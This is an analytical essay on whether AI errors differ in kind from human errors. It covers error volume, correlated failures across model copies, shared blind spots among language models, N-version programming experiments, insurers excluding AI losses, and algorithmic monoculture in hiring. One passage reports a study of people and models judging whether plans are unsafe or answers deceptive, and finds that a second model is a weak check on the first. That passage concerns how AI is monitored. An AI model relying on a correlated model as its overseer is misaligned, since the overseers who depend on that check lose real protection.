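If the AI errs less often than people, every decision it takes over from them adds to the number of errors avoided. Waymo's record so far implies about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. At ten times the distance and the same rates, the difference would be about 8,400. Waymo's own injury crashes would also rise, from about 180 to about 1,800, and a critic who looked only at that total would think the roads were becoming more dangerous.

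The calculation depends on which human the AI replaces. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) compares medical AI with the best clinician who is reasonably available. An outstanding specialist would be too high a standard, because that specialist can't examine every patient, and the worst clinician on duty would be too low a standard.

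They also argue that a less accurate AI can sometimes be the better choice because it is cheaper or faster. Suppose 50,000 people need screening for a disease that one in a hundred of them has. The health service can afford specialists for only 10,000 people, who include 100 of the cases, and the specialists find 90 of them. For the same money, an AI could screen everyone and find 80% of the cases, or 400 out of 500. The AI would miss 100 cases and the specialists only 10, yet 310 more people would get a diagnosis. The specialists' error count looks better only because it leaves out the 400 sick people whom nobody examined.

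Mainz and his co-authors put limits on this. For example, a health service shouldn't accept more missed cancers to cure more headaches, however many headaches there are. That problem doesn't arise in the screening example, because the gains and losses involve the same disease, but patients whom the AI misses and the specialists would have diagnosed could still object.

### How to recognise a difference in kind

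Several of these objections to AI are about the number of errors. Total errors rise when AI adds decisions, and strange mistakes matter because more of them get past the checks. Neither objection shows that an AI error is worse than a human error that does the same damage.

To find a difference in kind, we can compare an AI with a group of people who make the same decisions, with the same error rate, the same total number of errors and equally serious consequences after all checks. If 10,000 doctors together examine ten million patients a year and seriously harm 1,000 of them, and one program does the same, the volume argument applies equally to both, and any reason to treat the program differently has to be something other than volume.

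Some reactions to AI fail this test. Malik cites research in which people expected machines to perform flawlessly and judged their failures more severely than human ones. That helps explain the public's anger, but a patient harmed by an AI program is no worse off than one harmed by a doctor.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, adds a useful safeguard against prejudice while answering a different parity argument, that since people can't fully explain their own decisions, nobody should demand more transparency from AI. Hill replies that hidden human reasoning is at least stable, similar from person to person and fairly safe, while the hidden workings of AI change quickly and could lead to disaster. He then imagines new kinds of humans who varied as much and changed as fast as AI does, and who might care as little about other people. He argues that we shouldn't trust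 them with our decisions either, so the stricter demand on AI is not a double standard.

Hill's objection is partly about risk, since the expected total for a system that might cause a disaster is higher than its recorded total. Once the true rates and totals are equal, that part of the objection no longer applies. But his thought experiment can be applied to any proposed difference. If 10,000 doctors all made their mistakes on the same day, if none of them could ever be held accountable for a mistake, or if one memo could change how all of them practised overnight, we might well want to treat them differently from ordinary doctors, even if they harmed no more patients.

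## When errors are correlated

If 10,000 doctors all made a year's mistakes on the same day, the year's total would be the same, but no health service could cope with that day. Critics think correlation sets AI apart from people because copies of one AI model might fail this way, and doctors don't.

Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each decision failed independently. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors, which is the sum of each decision's chance of being wrong, but it does change how much the actual number is likely to differ from the expected one.

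### The same average with a wider spread

Take N decisions, each with the same chance p of being wrong. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the errors in any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two decisions are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is Np. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that expected number, is

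variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each decision has a variance of p(1 − p), so N independent decisions have a total variance of Np(1 − p). Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) for each decision's pairing with each of the N − 1 others, or N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) in all. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the total number of errors typically is from its average.

For a system that makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives:

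| Correlation ρ | Expected errors a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 32 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | about 45 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | about 3,160 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 31,600 |

At ρ = 1, the decisions on a given day are either all correct or all wrong. One day in a thousand has a million errors and the rest have none.

At ρ = 0.01 the standard deviation is three times the average. The total can't fall below zero, so it must sometimes go very high. One pattern that fits is 11,000 errors on one day in eleven and none on the other ten. Another is about 990 errors on an ordinary day and a million on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A regulator would want to treat these two systems very differently, although both have the same error rate and the same ρ. Ten years of records from the second system would probably show no sign of correlation.

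The formula multiplies ρ by one less than the number of decisions, so a correlation too small to matter for one person can matter a lot at scale. For a human adviser who answers 25 questions a day, ρ = 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the daily error count only 11% higher than it would be if the errors were independent. For the system with a million decisions, the same ρ makes it about 100 times as high.

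Correlation makes the volume argument somewhat stronger than it was when it relied on averages. As volume grows, independent errors become more predictable, but correlated errors don't smooth out in the same way. At 100 million decisions a day, the system would make an average of 100,000 errors. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 316, or 0.3% of the average. With ρ = 0.01, it would be about 316,000, still three times the average.

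### Shocks and blind spots

One way errors can be correlated is through a shared shock, which causes many failures at once. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The AI equivalent would be an update that made every copy of a hospital program confuse milligrams with micrograms on the same morning.

Copies of an AI that share a blind spot all get the same kind of case wrong. For example, a diagnostic program might check a million patients a day and always miss one unusual form of meningitis, which one patient in 1,000 has. If these patients turned up independently of one another, the program would make about 1,000 errors a day with a standard deviation of 32, exactly as if its errors were independent. The daily totals would look normal. But all the errors would affect people with the same illness, and a patient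 who asked another copy for a second opinion would get the same wrong answer.

Asking more than one expert usually helps because one can catch what another misses, but this fails when they share a blind spot. If three readers each miss 1% of cases independently, all three will miss only one case in a million. If they all miss the same 1%, all three will miss one case in a hundred.

A blind spot can also turn into a shock when the difficult cases become common. If the unusual meningitis spread from one patient in 1,000 to one in 50, the program's errors would rise from 1,000 to 20,000 a day with no change to the program. The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup within minutes shared a blind spot of this kind, and they did little damage mainly because trucks are rarely towed backwards at an odd angle.

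### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies largely share the same blind spots, which limits the protection gained from using several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced 33%. On another benchmark, with 349 models and usually ten options to a question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

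More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. A likely explanation is that better models stop making careless mistakes, and their remaining errors are on questions that mislead everyone. If so, progress reduces the number of errors but makes it harder for one model to catch another's. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

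However, random choice is a weak baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who took the same test would also choose the most tempting ones more often. Without results from human test-takers, the 60% figure can't show that models are more alike than people are.

Models also make correlated errors on questions without a list of options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme quantities. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and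 all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them.

A July 2026 study shows how much this limits a committee of models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score:

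score = √r × W + √(1 − r) × ε

W is the part of the judgment that all the models share on a case, ε is the part specific to one model, and r is the correlation between two models' scores. For open models from different families, r averaged about 0.6. When one model judged the same case again, the median r was 1.00, so running it three times was hardly better than running it once.

A majority vote averages out ε, but it can't average out W. For a committee of unlimited size whose members are each right with probability a, the remaining error rate is

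Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) ÷ √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With a = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the result is about 14%. One model alone would be wrong 20% of the time. Five independent models voting together would be wrong only about 6% of the time, so five independent opinions are worth more than any number of correlated ones.

People seem less likely than a second model to make the same errors as the first. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and models 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe or an answer deceptive. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but often on different questions. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors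 and those of Google's Gemini.

People can lose that independence when they see the model's suggestions. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, but panels that had seen a list of Sonnet's suggestions were right only 20.6%. The researchers also tried many ways of deciding when to trust the person and when to trust the model, and on average these did no better than whichever of the two was more accurate. They chose tasks that are hard for models, so the correlations may differ on easier tasks.

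The 0.41 compares people with models. To find out whether AI errors are unusually correlated, we need to know how closely people's errors match one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In the paper's own test, three older models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

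The gap is large, but the human figure comes from other people answering other questions. The measure can also exaggerate how alike forecasters are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Models are probably more alike than people, but this comparison can't show by how much.

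None of these studies measures the ρ in the variance formula. They compare different models on the same case, whereas ρ is the correlation between one system's errors on different cases on the same day. The results are good evidence that a second model is a weak check on the first, but they provide very little evidence about how bad a system's worst day could be. The 0.01 in the example is invented.

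### People make the same mistakes too

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

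In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

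Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at the end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification, and they found shared faults across both universities. Even the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several mistakes that others had made. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson cautioned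 that other programs might give different results.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Their most common mistake was also geometrical. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, whose diameter is the distance between the outer two.

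By these figures, the students' programs failed together ten times as often as chance predicts, and the AI programs less than four times as often. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the students all wrote in Pascal and the agents used three languages. The 13 AI programs in Pascal failed together 419 times, where chance predicts fewer than three. The ratio depends so much on which programs are in the sample that the experiments can't show whether people's errors or AI agents' errors are more alike. They do show that people who have never spoken to each other can make the same mistakes.

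Voting reduced failures even when errors were correlated. Ron and colleagues found that a single AI program failed on average 387 times in a million, and a vote among three failed 131 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with twelve models and 224 problems, in which voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the fraction fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

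People who learned from the same teachers and textbooks tend to misread a problem in the same way. Some illnesses are also hard for any doctor to spot. Even if two doctors judged a patient with a spinal abscess independently, each with the average 62% chance of missing it, both would miss it about 38% of the time.

Shared prejudice also correlates people's errors. If many landlords distrust the same kind of surname, a tenant whom one landlord turns away has a worse than average chance with the next. Differences between judges tend to cancel out over many cases, but a bias they all share doesn't. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may have picked up some of our blind spots. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters were overconfident about much the same topics as the models, although this finding rests on only five categories of question.

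Human errors are also correlated. If American road deaths were independent of one another, a total of about 36,000 a year would vary by only about 190 from year to year. The rise of about 2,650 in 2020 was far larger, so something must have affected many drivers at once. But that rise was only about 7%, and it is hard to think of anything that would make every driver in the country miss a red light on the same morning.

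### Why a bad day is worse than its share of the total

Concentrated errors can do more damage than the same number spread out, because the services that limit the damage have a fixed capacity. Suppose each error by the system that makes a million decisions a day sends someone to hospital, and the hospitals can treat 1,200 such patients a day. If the errors are independent, the hospitals will practically never run out of room. If 11,000 errors happen on one day in eleven, 9,800 people will go without treatment that day, and some will die of injuries that doctors could easily have treated on any other day.

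Recovery also depends on whether losses are spread over time. In a town of 1,000 houses where one burns down each year, the family can stay with neighbours while builders replace the house. If all 1,000 houses instead burn down together once in 1,000 years, the average loss is the same, but the neighbours and local builders have lost their homes too. Many institutions depend on this kind of mutual help. For example, a bank that is short of cash can borrow from other banks, unless they are all short at the same time.

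A defender of the parity reply could accept all this and argue that the comparison is still about totals, because the untreated patients are extra harm that we should add to the count. That is correct but incomplete. When we count all the harm, some of what looks like a difference in kind becomes a difference in how much harm each error does.

An error count is weaker evidence of the underlying error rate when errors are correlated. When they are independent, a day's count from a million decisions is enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent. But a system with correlated errors can have an excellent record for decades because the day that accounts for much of its risk hasn't come yet. A hospital could reasonably be more cautious about such a system than about doctors with an identical record, because the doctors' record is a better guide to next year.

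Correlation also has advantages. A sudden wave of failures is hard to overlook, while 1,000 errors scattered over a country every day may be mistaken for bad luck, and a company can repair all the copies of a program at once. These advantages help only after the first failure, so they are worth most when that failure is small, such as an error that pauses a fleet of taxis. An error that gives a million patients the wrong dose may do most of its damage before anyone notices.

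### Why insurers are backing away

An insurer needs much more money in reserve to cover correlated errors than independent ones. Suppose that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, the number of claims will usually be within about 10 of the expected 100, so an insurer with $150 million in reserve can be almost certain of paying them all. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $10 billion in claims. The insurer then needs $10 billion in reserve to be able to pay, even though the expected loss is the same.

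This worry has contributed to insurers' retreat from covering AI-related damage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for these exclusions in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because a plaintiff said that AI was involved.

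CSIS compares the risk of a failure in a widely used model to the risks of pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents. All of these can cause more losses at once than private insurers can pay, and governments have often had to step in. The United States has backed the insurance of nuclear plants since 1957. Britain set up a pool for terrorism insurance in 1993, after bombings in London, and the United States created its own scheme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare similar support for catastrophic AI losses. It notes that an AI failure would be harder to certify than a nuclear accident, because everyone knows where the reactors are, while a faulty model may be in use at thousands of unrelated businesses.

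Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford one mistake by an AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. But a single loss of a few hundred million dollars seems insurable. OpenAI reportedly has cover for up to $300 million.

It is less clear how many companies have lost cover. Insurers have been asking regulators to approve three standard exclusions for generative AI, but a lawyer who handles insurance disputes said nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). AIG got permission for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Other policies don't mention AI,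 and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could leave claims in dispute. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers also have reasons to retreat that have nothing to do with correlation. Lawsuits over generative AI have multiplied, and insurers have few past claims to base prices on. They often can't tell which models a customer uses or how carefully. Insurers tend to react this way to new technologies. They also excluded computer attacks from ordinary policies, and over about 20 years they built a separate market for that cover. A few now sell separate AI cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. The retreat is therefore good evidence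 that insurers fear correlated AI losses, but it doesn't show how likely those losses are.

People, like machines, can cause correlated losses. A small group of terrorists, for example, can plan many attacks for the same hour. Insurers asked for government help with terrorism risk because the losses could occur together.

### A million identical clerks

Imagine a government office that employs a million human clerks to decide benefit claims. Each clerk is an exact copy of one conscientious woman, with her memories, training and habits. Each gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, a lower error rate than the varied clerks they replaced had.

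An office staffed by copies of one human clerk would still have a new problem, because the copies would make the same mistakes. If she had always misunderstood the rule for widowed fathers, every widowed father in the country would lose his claim, and appealing to the clerk at the next desk would be useless. If she were prone to panic at a certain kind of news, the whole office might mishandle its work on the same afternoon. A sensible government would keep some different clerks to hear appeals, and an insurer would be very nervous about covering the office.

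Copies make correlated errors, whether they are copies of a person or of a model. A million AI systems whose errors were as varied as people's would give us no more reason to worry about correlation than a million people do. Unlike people, though, models can be copied, and running copies is the ordinary way to use them. Variety is also hard to get, since models from competing companies share many of their mistakes.

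Making the clerks less alike also has a drawback, because similar cases can then get different answers. In the Miami immigration court, the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case. Identical judges would have given two applicants with the same story the same answer, which is what most people want from a court. But if that answer was wrong, it would have been wrong for both applicants, and neither would have had a chance of getting a judge who decided correctly.

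## When one model makes every decision of a kind

Two systems can make the same number of errors but spread them very differently across people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two have no job. If each company rejects a different pair, six people get one rejection each and can still work at either of the other two companies. Both cases have an error rate of 20% and six wrongful rejections.

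Independent errors rarely all fall on the same person, and the more employers there are, the less often they do. But when every employer uses the same model, anyone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. Critics call this systemic exclusion, and it is the main worry about monoculture, in which one model or rule makes all or most decisions of one type. It could be a difference in kind from independent human error, because it remains even when error rates and totals are equal.

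### The case against systemic exclusion

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) say that an employer who hires only people who enjoy puns is foolish but wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, and argue that applicants have no general right to a non-arbitrary one. Someone who hates puns can apply to another employer, who will have different quirks.

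Machine-learning systems pick up quirks too. One program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia well from lung scans had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. Patients who arrived by ambulance were more likely to have pneumonia. Similarly, if the few Williams College graduates in a hiring model's training data happened to be bad employees, the model might mark down every Williams graduate.

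Creel and Hellman think the moral problem begins when many employers use the same arbitrary rule. Shutting people out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. An accurate rule helps the employer, which is a justification, but they doubt it is always enough when the exclusion is very broad.

They want the state to stop one company's algorithms from dominating hiring or lending. But rival companies may train on the same data and reject the same people. Medical AI, for example, has been trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. So they also propose adding some randomness to the algorithms. Several models can perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals, and then an employer has no selfish reason to use only one.

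### Evidence that systems fail the same people

Toups and colleagues looked for such failures in nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three labelled emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three classified texts as positive or negative. The records ran from 2020 to 2022 and covered 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

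On all eleven datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than independent systems would have. On one set of recordings, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

Better models did little to reduce the number of texts that every system got wrong. Amazon's system made 303 fewer errors on a set of 12,000 texts in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 errors that both of its rivals also made, but it introduced 78 new errors that they also made, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong stayed the same.

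Some recordings are harder than others, so even unrelated systems would tend to fail on the same ones. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty could explain all of the shared failures only if about a quarter of the items were about 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They also had no trouble labelling a random sample of the faces that every system got wrong. Still, these systems were misreading recordings and faces, which is very different from leaving people without jobs.

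The earlier paper *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested a possible cause. It divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models failed independently.

The researchers trained models on German credit records and American census data. Models trained on the same records generally had a higher ratio than models trained on different records from the same source, although their average accuracy was nearly identical. A test with foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, models adapted from a shared foundation model failed together less than models trained from scratch, so shared components do not reliably predict shared failures.

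The best evidence about real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screened people by how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed its recommendations on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. The software turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, those figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. One likely reason for the gap is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad session could count against them for most of a year with every employer that used the software.

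The researchers contrast this with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers, some of which used algorithms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of centralised screening. But the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary, and a badly qualified one would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that decided independently. The contrast therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the software.

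Pymetrics also did not shut anyone out completely. When it ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

Language models may agree with one another more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten fairly small open models choose between pairs of invented applicants. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In 5.6% of cases before post-training, at least nine of the ten models usually rejected the same applicant. Afterwards the figure was 17.3%. Coin tosses would have given about 1%.

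Most of the increase seems to come from better agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want. But the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Qualifications can't explain that difference, because both groups had the same profiles apart from their graduation dates. No human recruiters judged the pairs, so the study can't show whether people would have agreed less or treated older applicants better.

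### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Monoculture can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can end up with worse employees after both switch to the same, more accurate algorithm, even if nothing unusual happens.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms have one vacancy each, and three people apply, one strong and two equally weak. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, or buy an algorithm that ranks the strong candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. Both firms can buy the same algorithm.

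If both firms buy the algorithm, they share one ranking, and the strong candidate goes without a job only when she is ranked last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, she goes without a job only when both recruiters pass her over. The first recruiter chooses a weak candidate 40% of the time. The second then ranks the other weak candidate above her 30% of the time. That 30% is the 20% in which the second recruiter ranks her last, plus half of the 20% in which she is second, because in the other half the candidate ranked above her has already been hired.

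40% × 30% = 12%

So the firms lose the strong candidate more often with the better algorithm. They would still both buy it, as this table of a firm's chance of hiring her shows:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 40.5% | 44% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival buys it too. But when both firms buy it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the strong candidate, compared with 44% when neither does.

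The recruiters do better because the strong candidate gets a second, independent assessment. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. After making its first choice, the committee may do better by meeting again the next day and ranking everyone afresh than by hiring its runner-up.

They prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters will have this effect, however good the recruiters are. Not every more accurate algorithm will. In the example, an algorithm that put the strong candidate last less than 12% of the time would beat the two recruiters.

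### If the number of jobs is fixed

Raghavan later defended monoculture against most objections. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that systemic exclusion is a poor objection to it in hiring, because a job that one person doesn't get goes to someone else.

Suppose two firms use the same ranking of candidates. The first hires the person at the top and rejects the runner-up, who is now at the top of the second firm's list. A candidate rejected by one firm can therefore still be hired by another. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

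The three-company example seemed to show otherwise because it assumed there was a job for everyone a company approved. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) explains that when vacancies are limited, firms have to set a higher cutoff if they use many algorithms than if they all use one. Many algorithms give each candidate many chances of a high score, so with the lower cutoff firms would hire more people than they need.

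Hedden and Raghavan also show that an individual's risk of missing out can be the same whether firms share one algorithm or use separate ones. Suppose candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each, and every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank them in six ways, and C gets no job in the two that put C last, ABC and BAC.

With two algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out in two situations:

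- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (3 rankings), which makes 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (3 rankings), which makes another 6.

That is 12 cases of 36, or one in three again.

The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose ten of the 100 candidates belong to one minority. Using 90 algorithms instead of one doesn't necessarily make it less likely that all ten miss out, because people can miss out without being at the bottom of every list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second will have no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the risk to a group depends on what we know about the algorithms. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group or other, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not.

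In later work, Creel argues that a person whose application no human considers has had no chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They add that human consideration is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that one shared algorithm need not leave the same people jobless year after year, because any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as recent performance and new qualifications. They also show that the same person can keep missing out when firms use different algorithms. If two firms, each with one job to fill, rank three candidates ABC and CBA, then B misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again. If the firms shared one algorithm, reversing its ranking would put a different person last.

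This reply is weaker when an algorithm penalises something that people can't change. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil told in a 2016 book. One employer after another rejected him, and he learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. The older applicants in the language-model experiment have a similar problem, because they can't change their age. When the number of jobs is fixed, someone else benefits from such a bias, but that doesn't help the people it keeps out.

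### What several judges do better

Hedden and Raghavan concede that many different algorithms usually choose better than a single algorithm of the same quality, because together they contain more information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one.

The concession Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns exploration, which means trying options that may turn out better than they look. Suppose the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to scroll past a good candidate. The platform may then rank the candidate as low quality and stop showing the profile, so nobody discovers the mistake. If recruiters used several platforms that didn't share data, the candidate could be unlucky on one and still do well on another. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, when everyone picks what looks best and enough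 time passes, one shared pool of information is more likely than several separate ones to misidentify the better of two options.

A single system can avoid both problems if it combines all the separate systems. In the hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged every firm's estimates did best. Another set of simulations followed 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Pooling all the firms' initial information again led to the best hires, and the firms learned roughly as much about the candidates as they did with separate information.

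Combining systems may be impractical, though. To reproduce the judgment of thousands of hiring managers, a company would have to keep asking them, and it bought the algorithm to save their time. But the simulations overstate how well separate algorithms perform, because they treat errors as independent when real models share many of their mistakes. Competition should also limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the common algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when firms can choose their own methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is often much smaller.

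### Decisions without a fixed number of places

The fixed-jobs argument works for anything scarce that someone else gets when one person misses out. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to university places and, roughly, to loans. It would also apply to a program that ranked patients for donor kidneys, since every available kidney would still go to somebody.

The argument that one person's rejection opens a place for someone else doesn't apply to most diagnoses. If every hospital uses a program that misses one form of meningitis, no other patient gets the diagnosis instead. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and they accept that monoculture can exclude more people where places are unlimited. Their example is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

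Benefit claims are a more serious example, at least where the law entitles everyone who qualifies. Suppose that 100,000 eligible people and 100,000 ineligible people apply, that each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that everyone who is refused appeals once. The appeal can go back to the same model, which gives the same answer, or to an equally accurate independent examiner.

| Outcome after appeal | Same model | Independent examiner |
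|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 5,000 | 250 |
| Ineligible people approved | 5,000 | 9,750 |
| Total wrong outcomes | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The independent examiner approves 4,750 eligible people who would otherwise be refused, but also 4,750 more ineligible ones, so the total number of errors doesn't change. The independent appeal is still clearly better when refusing money to a disabled person who can't work is worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify, as it usually is. The agency could also reduce wrongful refusals by making its one model more lenient, but that would do little for a claimant whose circumstances the model badly misreads.

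Second opinions in medicine involve a similar trade-off. A patient who keeps seeing new doctors is more likely to find one who spots a real disease, but also one who diagnoses a disease that isn't there. If a cheap, safe test can then check the diagnosis, the extra false alarms do little harm.

The objection to having one model make every decision of a kind is therefore strongest when places are unlimited, a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful approval, and people would otherwise have had an independent second chance. The last condition often doesn't hold, because many people never appeal or see another doctor.

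### People also exclude the same people

Doctors can fail the same patients too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs made errors on the same images more often than expected by chance, and the tendency was stronger in the dermatologists. Only the models' pattern varied with skin tone. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession.

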